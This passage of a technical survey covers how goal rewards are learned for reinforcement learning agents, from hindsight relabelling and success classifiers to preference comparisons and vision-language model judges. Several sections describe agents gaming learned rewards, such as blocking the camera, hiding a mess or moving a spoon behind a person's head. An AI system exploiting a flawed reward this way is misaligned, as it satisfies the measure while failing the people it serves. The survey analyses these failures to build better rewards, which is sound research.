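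Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show that a simpler method can do similar work. One network encodes the state and action as $\phi(s,a)$, another encodes the goal as $\psi(g)$, and their dot product $f$ learns to separate future states from random ones. After ideal training, $f$ is the logarithm of the odds, so odds of 4 correspond to about 1.39. The reward behind this is

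$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(s'=g \mid s,a)$$

and its Q-function equals $p(g)\,e^{f}$. The policy then picks actions whose encoding best matches that of the goal. On this view, relabelling with future states is a reinforcement learning algorithm in its own right and needs no separate reward. The simplification has a cost, though. Without the recursion, $f$ reflects the average behaviour recorded under many different goals, and may understate what a policy could do if it pursued $g$ throughout.

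### Imitation without any reward

Relabelling can also work without a value function. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduces goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which treats every rollout as an expert demonstration of how to reach the states it visited. If the agent took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and was in $s_{t+h}$ after $h$ steps, the policy learns to output $a_t$ in $s_t$ when the goal is $s_{t+h}$ and $h$ steps remain. A 50-step rollout yields 1,225 such examples. The retrained policy collects new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

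Its objective is to be at the goal when the episode ends, so a slow route counts for as much as a fast one. Ghosh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of success $J(\pi)$ for the case where relabelling uses only final states:

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 + c$$

Here $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ is the imitation objective, $T$ is the length of the episode, $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is the largest difference between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. For $T = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.98, while $J$ can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees little unless the two policies are nearly identical. A stronger result holds for worlds without randomness. If the data-collecting policy tries every action, the policy that imitates best also succeeds most often.

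With randomness, imitation can make a good policy worse. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show why by writing the imitating policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto Q(s,a,g)\,\beta(a \mid s)$$

where $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the behaviour in the data, averaged over all the goals the agent was pursuing. Imitation thus first mixes the policies for different goals and then reweights the mixture in favour of actions that tend to reach $g$. The reweighting improves on the mixture, but the mixture may be much worse than the policy the agent started with.

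A one-step task shows this. Going left leads to goal A 80% of the time and to goal B 20% of the time, and going right does the reverse. The agent starts with the best possible policy, left for A and right for B, and succeeds 80% of the time. If both goals are equally common, the mixture goes left half the time. Reweighting for A gives left a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and right a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the new policy for A goes left only 80% of the time. Its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 because the agent has also copied the times it went right and reached A by luck. C-learning would avoid this mistake because its odds for A are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for left and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for right, and its policy chooses the action with higher odds.

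In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, one round of imitation lowers returns by about 13%. They prove that in some environments every further round makes the policy worse. A larger network or more data would not help, because the problem is the distribution the policy imitates. They also give a simple modification that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

GCSL has a second weakness, which is that it throws away the fact that a rollout missed its intended goal. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, put that information back. Suppose a rover sets out for point B and ends up at point C. Their network estimates the probability that an action leads to a given goal. For C, the rover's actions get a target of 1, as in GCSL. For B, the target is a learned similarity between C and B, which estimates whether the two are close in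 time in the agent's own experience. The loss for the original goal $g$ is

$$\gamma^{T-t}\, H\big(p_\theta(g \mid s_t,a_t),\; p_\varphi(s_T,g)\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the estimated probability of success, $p_\varphi$ the similarity and $H$ the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two agree. If the similarity is 0.1, training pulls the estimate for B towards 0.1, and the factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ makes early actions count for less. The method matched or beat leading methods based on GCSL and on hindsight replay, in tasks with discrete and with continuous actions. But the similarity is a learned reward in all but name. If it mistakes C for B, the agent learns that its miss was a success.

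### Time in videos and demonstrations

An untrained robot rarely finishes a task, so its own rollouts provide little information about how far it is from finishing. Videos of people can provide that information instead. *VIP* (2022), short for value-implicit pre-training, trains an image encoder entirely on varied videos of humans. Its objective comes from reinforcement learning theory and is an implicit form of time-contrastive learning, which uses the order of frames to decide which of them should have similar encodings. The encoder then provides a visual reward for robot tasks it was not trained on. With this reward, a real robot could learn from a fixed set of only a handful of trajectories. However, the videos show how people make progress, and a change that takes a human hand a second may take a gripper far longer or be impossible for it.

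Demonstrations on the robot itself remove that mismatch. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes a two-stage method for robots controlled by large pretrained models. In the first stage, the model imitates demonstrations and learns to predict the steps to go until success. In the second, the robot practises with a reward computed from these predictions. The value function of the demonstrators' policy $\mu$ is minus the expected number of steps:

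$$V^{\mu}(o_t,g) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[-\text{steps-to-go}\big] = -d(o_t,g)$$

where $o_t$ is the robot's observation. If the reward is the number of steps by which the prediction falls, it splits into two parts:

$$d(o_t,g) - d(o_{t+1},g) = (1-\gamma)V^{\mu}(o_{t+1},g) + \big[\gamma V^{\mu}(o_{t+1},g) - V^{\mu}(o_t,g)\big]$$

In the discounted sum of rewards, the bracketed terms of successive steps cancel except at the two ends of the rollout, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The remaining core reward is high in states from which the demonstrators would soon reach the goal, which encourages the policy to stay in states where the demonstrations are a good guide.

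The model predicts a probability distribution over the number of steps left to reach the goal. When an attempt goes wrong, this distribution can split into several peaks, some for a quick recovery and some for a slow one. The average may then fall between the peaks, at a number of steps that hardly any real attempt would take.

### Long routes in fixed datasets

Recent work uses time to compensate for the sparse reward in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions itself. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, calculates how much discounting shrinks this reward. If two ways of continuing both stay outside the goal until step $T$ and then reach it with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, their values at step $t$ differ by only $\gamma^{T-t}(p_1-p_2)$. With 500 steps to go and $\gamma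 = 0.99$, certain success and certain failure differ by less than 0.007, and a small error in the value function can hide that difference.

Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, replace the sparse reward with one that looks far ahead. They first train a generative model of the occupancy measure, the distribution of discounted future states $s^+$ that follow a state and action in the dataset. The reward is minus the squared Wasserstein-2 distance from this distribution to the goal. For a single goal state, that is the average squared distance between the future states and the goal:

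$$r(s,a,g) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s^+ - g \rVert^2\big]$$

Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line. An action that leads to 1 or 3 with equal probability earns −(1² + 3²)/2 = −5, and one that always leads to 2 earns −2² = −4, so the reward penalises spread as well as distance. In practice, a second network learns to approximate this reward directly from the generative model, without sampling futures.

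Venugopal and colleagues prove that the shortest-path policy remains optimal under this reward, given assumptions about reachability, the environment's dynamics and the coverage of the data. These assumptions matter because the formula still measures straight-line distance between states. The reward is useful because it uses future states. The plain distance from the current state to the goal did worse as a reward than the sparse reward alone.

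The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Venugopal and colleagues report on OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching. GCIQL, the goal-conditioned form of the offline algorithm implicit Q-learning, uses the sparse reward. Occupancy reward shaping and Go-Fresh both build on GCIQL. Go-Fresh adds rewards from shortest paths through a graph of recorded states.

| Dataset | GCIQL | Contrastive RL | Go-Fresh | Occupancy reward shaping |
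|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, giant maze | 0 | 39 | 30 | 56 |
| Ant robot, large maze, exploratory data | 1 | 0 | 38 | 22 |
| Moving three cubes | 7 | 6 | 18 | 37 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 26 | 0 | 74 | 70 |
| Scene with drawer and other objects | 51 | 19 | 56 | 80 |
| Mean of all 13 datasets | 20.0 | 13.7 | 35.8 | 44.2 |

Contrastive learning did well on mazes but poorly on tasks with objects, so estimating future states well does not guarantee good control. On three control tasks built from DIII-D fusion reactor data, the new reward came first on two and was within the margin of error of the best method on the third. Using the reward directly as the Q-function worked worse than learning a Q-function from it, as was also the case when dynamical distances were used greedily. Venugopal and colleagues expect the reward to help little on tasks such as a long combination lock, where almost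 every state leads to futures far from success.

Zhang's own method, RSIQL, keeps the reward of −1 per step but waives the charge on transitions that seem to lead somewhere. A separately trained value function $\bar V$ compares the current state with the state 25 steps later in the same recorded rollout, and the reward becomes 0 if

$$\bar V(s_{t+25},g) - \bar V(s_t,g) > 0.6 \sum_{i=0}^{24} \gamma^i$$

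On three tasks under matched conditions, the method raised the average score from 38.8 to 72.6. Removing the penalty from random transitions left the score at 38.8, and removing it wherever a state 25 steps later existed gave 41.9, so nearly all the gain came from choosing the right transitions. Across 18 OGBench datasets, the method averaged 51.9%, compared with 20.0% for GCIQL and 48.3% for HIQL, which first picks an intermediate goal and then an action. It was weaker at navigating large mazes from images, where contrastive learning scored much higher.

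The test for progress relies on a signal that fades with distance from the goal, as the sparse reward's does. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an exact value function, even 25 perfect steps pass the test only if they end within about 50 steps of the goal. RSIQL also doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In training, a 30-step detour incurs no penalty if every transition passes, while a direct 10-step route incurs a penalty of 10 if none does.

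We can't tell from either set of averages which of the two new methods is better, because the datasets differ and so do the scores of shared baselines. For HIQL in the giant ant maze, Venugopal and colleagues report 72% and Zhang reports 16%.

### Goals that many states satisfy

Nearly all of these methods take a particular state as the goal. To ask for folded laundry, a user would have to supply a picture of one folded pile, and the temporal distance would count the steps to that pile. A shirt folded at the other end of the table may still be many steps from the pictured state. The agent would then get a low reward for a finished job, and this false negative occurs even if the learned distance is exact. The Craftax goals, such as holding five pieces of wood, raise the same problem.

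The mathematics extends easily to sets of states, since the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest member and the probability of reaching it is the density $p_+$ summed over its members. But someone has to define the set. For goals that concern only part of the state, C-learning needs the user to supply a function that extracts the relevant coordinates. This works for the position of a robot's centre of mass but not for a goal such as "folded". Zhang and colleagues exclude abstract goals from their method unless someone can map them to observable states or to rules that a computer can check.

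Running forward has no final state. Hartikainen and colleagues adapted their method to this task by always choosing the state furthest along as the next goal, using a program in place of the person who would normally choose. The choices express what the user wants, but the agent sees only the last state chosen, and its reward doesn't capture what the preferred states had in common.

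## How is a goal reward learned from a few human labels?

A model can learn what successful states have in common if people label enough of them, but nobody can label every state an agent visits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of open research problems, calls this setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees the true reward on only a small fraction of its time steps or episodes, but its performance is measured on all of them. Learning is very slow if the agent ignores the unlabelled episodes. Instead, a model can be fitted to the rewards the agent has seen and used to predict the rest. The unlabelled episodes are then useful too, because they show how the world responds to the agent's actions.

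A cleaning robot's true reward might be a person's detailed inspection of the room. The robot could learn that a quick answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of the inspection, and later that the absence of visible dirt predicts it almost as well. These substitutes are easier to obtain, but they predict the result only under certain conditions. If the robot sweeps a mess under the rug, no dirt is visible but the inspection still goes badly. The reward model can learn this only from a label on such an episode, and a random sample may not contain one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore considers active learning, in which the agent requests labels where they would help most, the most interesting version.

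Labels can also be missing for whole environments. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent knows the reward in a few environments and has to learn from experience in others where nobody can compute the reward.

### Success classifiers

For a yes-or-no goal, the reward model can be a classifier that outputs the probability $p(y=1 \mid s)$ that state $s$ is a success. A common choice of reward is the logarithm of this probability:

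$$\hat r(s) = \log p(y=1 \mid s)$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. The logarithm often rises smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, so it also provides partial credit.

A user can easily collect examples of success by arranging the scene and photographing it. Failures are harder to collect because the examples should cover every way of failing. One simple option is to use images of the robot moving at random. If the task is to push a mug onto a coaster, random movements rarely put the gripper between the camera and the coaster. Neither set of images then shows that view, so the training data doesn't determine the classifier's output for it. If that output is high, the policy may well find the view, since reinforcement learning searches for states with high reward. The classifier can have this flaw even if it is almost perfectly accurate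 on new success photos and new images of random movement.

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) took the classifier's failure examples from the policy itself. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps: the current policy collects states, the classifier learns to tell the user's success states from the collected ones, and the policy trains on the updated reward. In the mug example, once the policy starts to produce images of the hidden coaster, they enter the training data as failures. Their score then falls and the policy has to try something else, so nobody needs to anticipate the trick.

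As the policy improves, its states come to resemble the user's examples, and the best output of an ordinary classifier approaches one half for both. VICE therefore builds the policy's own action probability into the classifier:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Training adjusts only $f$, which estimates the log-probability of success. If $e^f$ is 0.6 and the policy chooses action $a$ with probability 0.2, then $D$ is 0.75. If the policy later chooses $a$ with probability 0.6, $D$ falls to 0.5 without any change in $f$.

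VICE treats success as an event, and the user decides whether it should happen at every step, at one particular step or at least once. If $e_t = 1$ means that the event happens at step $t$, the value of an action under the "at least once" rule is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big(p(e_t=1 \mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t=0 \mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big)$$

where $e^{V}$ is the probability that the event happens later. With a probability of 0.2 now and 0.5 later, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. When a simulated arm had to throw a block at a target, this rule brought the block to within 0.25 of the target at its closest, against 0.36 for the "every step" rule, though the average distances were about the same.

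In the main comparison, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 m away, with 500 success states as examples. With a classifier trained once, using failures from a random policy, the robot ended 2.7 m from the goal on average. VICE reduced this to 0.6 m. On a pushing task with camera images and 10,000 success states, the final distance was 0.25 with the classifier and 0.09 with VICE. VICE also came closer than an agent with the true yes-or-no reward, which ended 1.6 m from the goal in crawling and 0.17 in pushing, probably because VICE's graded output gives some guidance before the first success. The crawling results varied a lot between the five runs, so VICE's advantage over the true reward is less certain on that task.

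### Asking about the highest-scoring states

Photographing thousands of success states is impractical. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, needed only 80 images per task because a person also labeled states during training. At fixed intervals, the robot showed the person the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query, and the person marked it as a success or failure.

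Active learning methods often request labels for the examples where the classifier is least certain, but this worked less well. A reward classifier mainly has to avoid false positives in the states that the policy is trained to reach, which are the states with the highest scores.

The full method, VICE-RAQ, combines these questions with VICE. VICE already uses every visited state as an example of failure, so a "no" changes nothing, while a "yes" also adds the state to the success examples. Singh and colleagues also adapted VICE to off-policy learning, so it could reuse old experience and train on a physical robot within hours.

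The table shows success rates over ten trials with the real robot, which saw only camera images.

| Task | Questions | Training time | Classifier trained once | Questions only | VICE only | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

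Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since a policy that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in all ten about one time in nine. But the gap between 0% and 100% success is far too large to be chance. People answered questions about no more than 0.4% of the robot's steps.

The bookshelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest. A single goal image would have specified one slot, but the classifier learned from examples of both placements, so it could reward either. However, it covers only one task, and the next needs another 80 images and more questions.

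### One reward model for many instructions

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, made the instruction an input to the classifier. Their method is called AGILE, for adversarial goal-induced learning from examples. They tested it in a 5 × 5 grid where an agent moves coloured blocks according to 990 possible instructions, written in a formal language, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. Training works as follows:

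1. The agent receives an instruction $c$ and acts for 30 steps. The algorithm stores each state it reaches in a buffer, paired with $c$.
2. The algorithm draws positive examples from a fixed dataset of instructions, each paired with a state that satisfies it.
3. It draws negative examples from the agent's buffer.
4. The reward model $D(c,s)$ learns to output the probability that a pair is a positive example.
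5. The policy trains with a reward of 1 in states where $D(c,s)$ is above 0.5, and 0 elsewhere.

A good policy undermines step 3, because more and more of the "negative" examples are states that satisfy the instruction. Suppose a share $q$ of the agent's states are successes, spread over the possible arrangements in the same proportions as the dataset. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best output for a successful state is

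$$D(c,s) = \frac{p_+(s \mid c)}{p_+(s \mid c) + q\,p_+(s \mid c)} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

where $p_+$ is the distribution of states in the dataset. When 10% of the agent's states are successes, this is 0.91. When 80% are, it is 0.56, barely above the threshold. If the agent also favours one arrangement and produces it twice as often as these proportions imply, the output for that arrangement is 1/(1 + 1.6) = 0.38. The agent then gets no reward for a correct result. This false negative makes the policy worse, even though the classifier has fitted its training data perfectly.

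To remedy this, AGILE ranks each batch of negative examples by $D(c,s)$ and discards the highest-scoring ones, since they are the most likely to be successes. Discarding the top 75% gave the best results. When Bahdanau and colleagues kept more, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance started to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too many is also harmful, because the highest-scoring examples include failures with wrongly high scores, which are the most informative negatives. Singh and colleagues had a person sort such high-scoring states into successes and failures, whereas AGILE drops them all, and the share it drops has to be tuned for each task.

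With this setting, the agent followed 99.5% of instructions. With a programmed reward, the same algorithm learned more slowly. It reached 99.9% when it was also trained to predict rewards. AGILE's reward model produced many false positives early in training. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest these may have helped by giving the agent easier targets.

The reward model also worked for new instructions and new physics. When 10% of the instructions were left out of training, the agent followed them just as successfully as the others. When red squares were made immovable, success on instructions that involved them fell from 98% to 52%. Only the policy had to adapt, because the meaning of "above" had not changed. Further training with the old reward model frozen raised success to 69%.

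AGILE needed many examples in total but few per goal. It reached about 60% success with 8,000 examples, or eight per instruction, and did best with 130,000, or about 130 per instruction. A program generated all the examples. A harder test used 36 instructions to build shapes such as a line or a circle of blocks. In total, 390 million different states could satisfy these instructions. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no reward function for this test and judged 200 attempts by eye. After training on 100,000 examples, the agent built the right shape in 92% of attempts with four blocks on the grid, but only 24% with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

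### Learning from successes and unlabelled attempts

The agent's experience is an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, but VICE and AGILE both start by assuming that all of it is failure. Positive-unlabelled learning instead trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mixture. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied this method to rewards.

Let $P$ be the known successes, $U$ the agent's unlabelled states and $N$ the failures among them, which nobody has identified. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in $U$. Write $L_1$ for the classifier's average loss when the label is "success" and $L_0$ for its average loss when the label is "failure". Ideally, training would minimise

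$$\eta\,L_1(P) + (1-\eta)\,L_0(N)$$

The second term looks impossible to compute without labelled failures. But if the successes in $U$ resemble those in $P$, the loss on the mixture is $L_0(U) = \eta L_0(P) + (1-\eta)L_0(N)$, and therefore

$$(1-\eta)\,L_0(N) = L_0(U) - \eta\,L_0(P)$$

Suppose half of the agent's states are successes. Labelling all its states as failures gives an average loss of 1.4, and labelling the known successes as failures gives 2.3. The failures' contribution is then 1.4 − 0.5 × 2.3 = 0.25. The subtraction removes the penalty for scoring the agent's successes highly, without requiring anyone to identify them. A flexible network can drive this estimate below zero, even though the true loss can't be negative, so Xu and Denil use a version that limits how far below zero it can go.

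The method assumes that the agent's successes resemble the known ones, so a robot that folds a shirt correctly in an unfamiliar way may still get no reward. Someone also has to choose $\eta$, much as AGILE's user has to choose how many negatives to discard. In a simulated lifting task, low values made the classifier score everything as a failure, high values made it score everything as a success, and 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil kept $\eta$ fixed, although the true share of successes rises as the policy improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also sets $\eta$ to 0.5 when learning a reward from a fixed dataset.

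Xu and Denil compared their positive-unlabelled method with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the agent's behaviour. Both classifiers took camera images as input. As the lifting policy improved, the standard classifier kept classifying the demonstrations in its training set as expert but increasingly rejected new ones, a sign that it had memorised irrelevant details. The positive-unlabelled classifier accepted both throughout. The policy trained with it came close to the expert's performance at lifting. At stacking cubes, it clearly beat the standard method but remained below the expert.

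They also used the same mathematics to identify where a learned reward is reliable. They trained a classifier with reward-labelled states as positives and the agent's states as unlabelled data, and kept the reward only where the classifier's output was above 0.5. Without this filter, a lifting robot dropped the object while its gripper was out of the camera's view and still received a high reward, and a stacking robot blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The filter set the reward to zero in such states.

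### Comparing attempts

People can also compare two attempts without deciding whether either succeeded. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of the learned reward over the two clips, the model predicts that a person prefers the first with probability

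$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the learned rewards over two clips sum to 3 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 0.88. Training adjusts the reward function so that these predictions match people's choices. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the current reward and produces new clips to compare.

Comparing clips also works for teaching behaviour that has no final state. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which were collected in under an hour. But when the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, so comparisons alone rank attempts without determining how much reward counts as success.

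They also took more labels than Singh and colleagues needed, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

| Study | Labels or examples | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 500 to 10,000 success states | One simulated task |
| Singh and colleagues | 80 success images and 25 to 75 answers | One task on a real robot |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | 8,000 to 130,000 instruction–state pairs | 990 instructions in a grid |
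| Christiano and colleagues | 700 comparisons | One simulated robot task |
| Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 comparisons | One Atari game |

With 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward in their simulated robot tasks. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. The timing of the comparisons mattered. When they all came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

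Adding many more labels doesn't solve this problem if they all come from the wrong states. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used 52,326 comparisons per task. A program generated them all from the true reward before the policy began to learn. The learned rewards predicted 93 to 98% of new comparisons correctly. But policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching a point with a simulated arm, compared with 83% for policies trained on the true reward. The corresponding rates were 60% and 99% for feeding a person, and 1% and 97% for scratching an itch.

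In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model learned a reward that kept rising as the spoon moved towards the back of the person's head, so the policy moved it in that direction and even behind the head. This policy scored higher on the learned reward than the one trained on the true reward, so it had optimised its reward successfully, but the reward was wrong. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data, and it performed even worse. Xu and Denil's filter had a similar purpose and did help, so the success of this idea seems to depend heavily on how it is carried out.

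### Learning from successful demonstrations alone

Large collections of robot demonstrations now make it possible to train a reward model without labels for each new task. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2026) trains its model on videos of people handling objects and on robot demonstrations, with no examples of failure. A frozen image encoder turns each frame into a latent. From four past frames and a written instruction, the model predicts how the latent would change over the next half second if the task were going well. The reward depends on how closely the actual change matches this prediction.

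Let $u$ be the actual change and $v$ the predicted one. Let $m$ be the length of the shorter vector divided by the length of the longer, so that $m = 1$ when they are equally long. The reward is

$$\hat r = m\cos(u,v) - 0.3\,(1-m)$$

limited to values between −1 and 1. A movement in the right direction and of the right size earns 1. One that is 60 degrees off and half as large earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.10, and a robot that stalls when it should be moving earns about −0.3. A progress reward might stay high after the robot drops an object near the goal, because the scene still looks almost finished. This reward falls when the drop happens, because the object moves in a way the model did not predict.

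On 400 real-robot recordings, the average reward was higher for a random success than for a random failure 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the successes were 200 human demonstrations and 34 policy attempts, while all 166 failures came from the policy. A score that only separated human demonstrations from policy attempts would reach 93%.

The policy experiments are more informative. In simulation, agents trained from scratch with this reward learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time, while agents trained with Robo-Dopamine, a competing progress reward, succeeded at neither task. On four tasks with a real robot, Zhang and colleagues used the reward to label a fixed set of demonstrations and policy attempts. They then used a value function trained on these labels to guide an existing policy, and the policy's success rate rose from 17% to 34.5%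 over 200 trials. With Robometer, the best competing reward, the success rate was 28%. The improvement over the original policy is clear, but the difference between the two rewards (69 successes against 56) could be chance.

Dream2Reward moves most of the human effort from labelling each task to collecting demonstrations in advance. It takes the goal as a written instruction, and its scores fall when the instruction doesn't match the video, so it could in principle score one recording against several goals. But it scores each half second of movement without checking whether the goal has been achieved. A correct movement that differs from the predicted one would score low, much like an unfamiliar success in positive-unlabelled learning.

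## How well do vision-language models work as goal rewards?

Vision-language models (VLMs) are neural networks pretrained on large collections of images and text. To use one as a goal reward, the user describes the goal in a sentence, and the model scores how well an image or video of the robot matches it. In principle this suits relabelling well, because the model can score one recording against any number of sentences without new labels or a new classifier.

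Researchers get rewards from a VLM in three ways. They measure the similarity between its encodings of the image and the sentence, ask it whether the robot succeeded, or ask it how far the task has progressed.

### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP, a VLM from 2021, consists of an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$. Its training pulls the encodings of an image and its caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine similarity of the two encodings as the reward for a sentence $l$:

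$$\hat r(s,l) = \frac{E_T(l)\cdot E_I(s)}{\lVert E_T(l)\rVert\,\lVert E_I(s)\rVert}$$

The image encoding doesn't depend on the goal, so scoring a stored frame against another sentence takes little more than a dot product.

With prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including the splits and the lotus position. It held its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Kneeling worked only with the largest public CLIP model; the three smaller ones had a 0% success rate. The success rate for kneeling also depended on how the simulator looked, rising from 36% with the original graphics to 91% with more realistic colours, and to 100% with those colours and a better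 camera position.

The method did worse in later tests. In *GoalLadder*, Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) kept the simulators' original graphics, and the CLIP reward failed on almost all of their seven control tasks. RoboCLIP, which *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes as comparing a whole video with the task description, also did poorly on most of them.

### Asking whether the task is done

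A VLM that generates text can answer a question about success directly. Its answer becomes a probability if the program reads the scores $z_1$ and $z_0$ that the model gives to the words "true" and "false". Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, uses

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T} + e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}$$

where the biases $b$ and the temperature $T$ are fitted so that the probabilities match observed success rates. With $T = 0.9$ and no biases, a lead of 2 for "true" gives a probability of 0.90.

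Current models judge fairly well whether a robot has succeeded at a task. On 268 recordings of one type of robot arm, GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 93.3% from four frames per attempt. Chen's own model, fine-tuned partly on that type of arm and given at least ten frames, reached 95.2%. On 459 recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, its balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% it scored before fine-tuning. Some attempts can't be judged from video. A person who labelled 200 public recordings could not tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them.

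Chen's model takes 0.26 seconds and costs about $0.00019 per judgment. The 40 million judgments estimated earlier for hindsight relabelling on a simulated pushing task would cost about $7,600 and take one processor four months if it handled them one at a time. The model is far cheaper than human labelling but slow compared with checking the goal in a few lines of code. Chen did not train a policy with the model.

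Accuracy also depends on what the model sees. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, tested a VLM on images of a robot turning a faucet, half of them failures in which the arm was posed as if it had succeeded. The model was right 42% of the time from the current image alone, and 100% when it also saw the scene before and after a successful attempt. Even with an unobstructed view, it recognised only 20% of successes when the arm's pose differed from that in the demonstration. Each test used only 20 images of one task, but the errors resemble those of image similarity, which depends more on the arm than on the object.

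### Estimating progress

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, ask a VLM what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a video. When the frames are in order, the model tends to give steadily rising percentages whatever the robot does. Their method, generative value learning, therefore shuffles the frames so that the model has to use the content of each one. The prompt identifies only the first frame, because many videos look just as plausible backwards. It can also include other shuffled videos with the correct percentages, and these examples help even if they show a different task or a human hand.

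Ma and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets. They introduced a measure called value-order correlation, which is the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. Scores were strongly positive on most datasets. But the measure has a weakness as a test of rewards, because nearly all the videos show successful demonstrations. A model that only recognised which frames came later would score perfectly and might still rate a failed attempt as complete.

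### Turning successes into failures

Large robot datasets have the same bias towards success, which makes them poor training data for a reward model. Lee and colleagues addressed this in RoboReward with "inverse-HER", which reverses hindsight replay by turning successes into failures. Given a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a pipeline of language models and VLMs might write the instruction "clean the pot", for which the video gets the lowest score. If the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, the video gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper. The pipeline also cuts successful videos short while keeping the original instruction. A final check discards examples whose score doesn't fit a five-point scale, from no relevant change (1) to perfect completion (5).

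Lee and colleagues added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials scored by people, to their training data. They fine-tuned VLMs with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 examples. People checked all 2,831 examples in a separate benchmark. The 4B model's predictions were off by 0.845 points on average. The error rose to 1.075 when the training data left out shortened videos, one of the two kinds of artificial failure, and to 1.450 when it left out both kinds.

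On the RoboArena part of the benchmark, however, training on the artificial failures made almost no difference (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). Much of the rest of the benchmark consists of failures generated by the same pipeline, so the large overall improvement partly reflects the match between training and test data. That improvement is weaker evidence about the failures a robot produces on its own in an unfamiliar task.

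Of the 22 models tested, RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. These general models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Error also varied greatly between datasets. GPT-5's ranged from about 0.3 on some to almost 1.4 on another.

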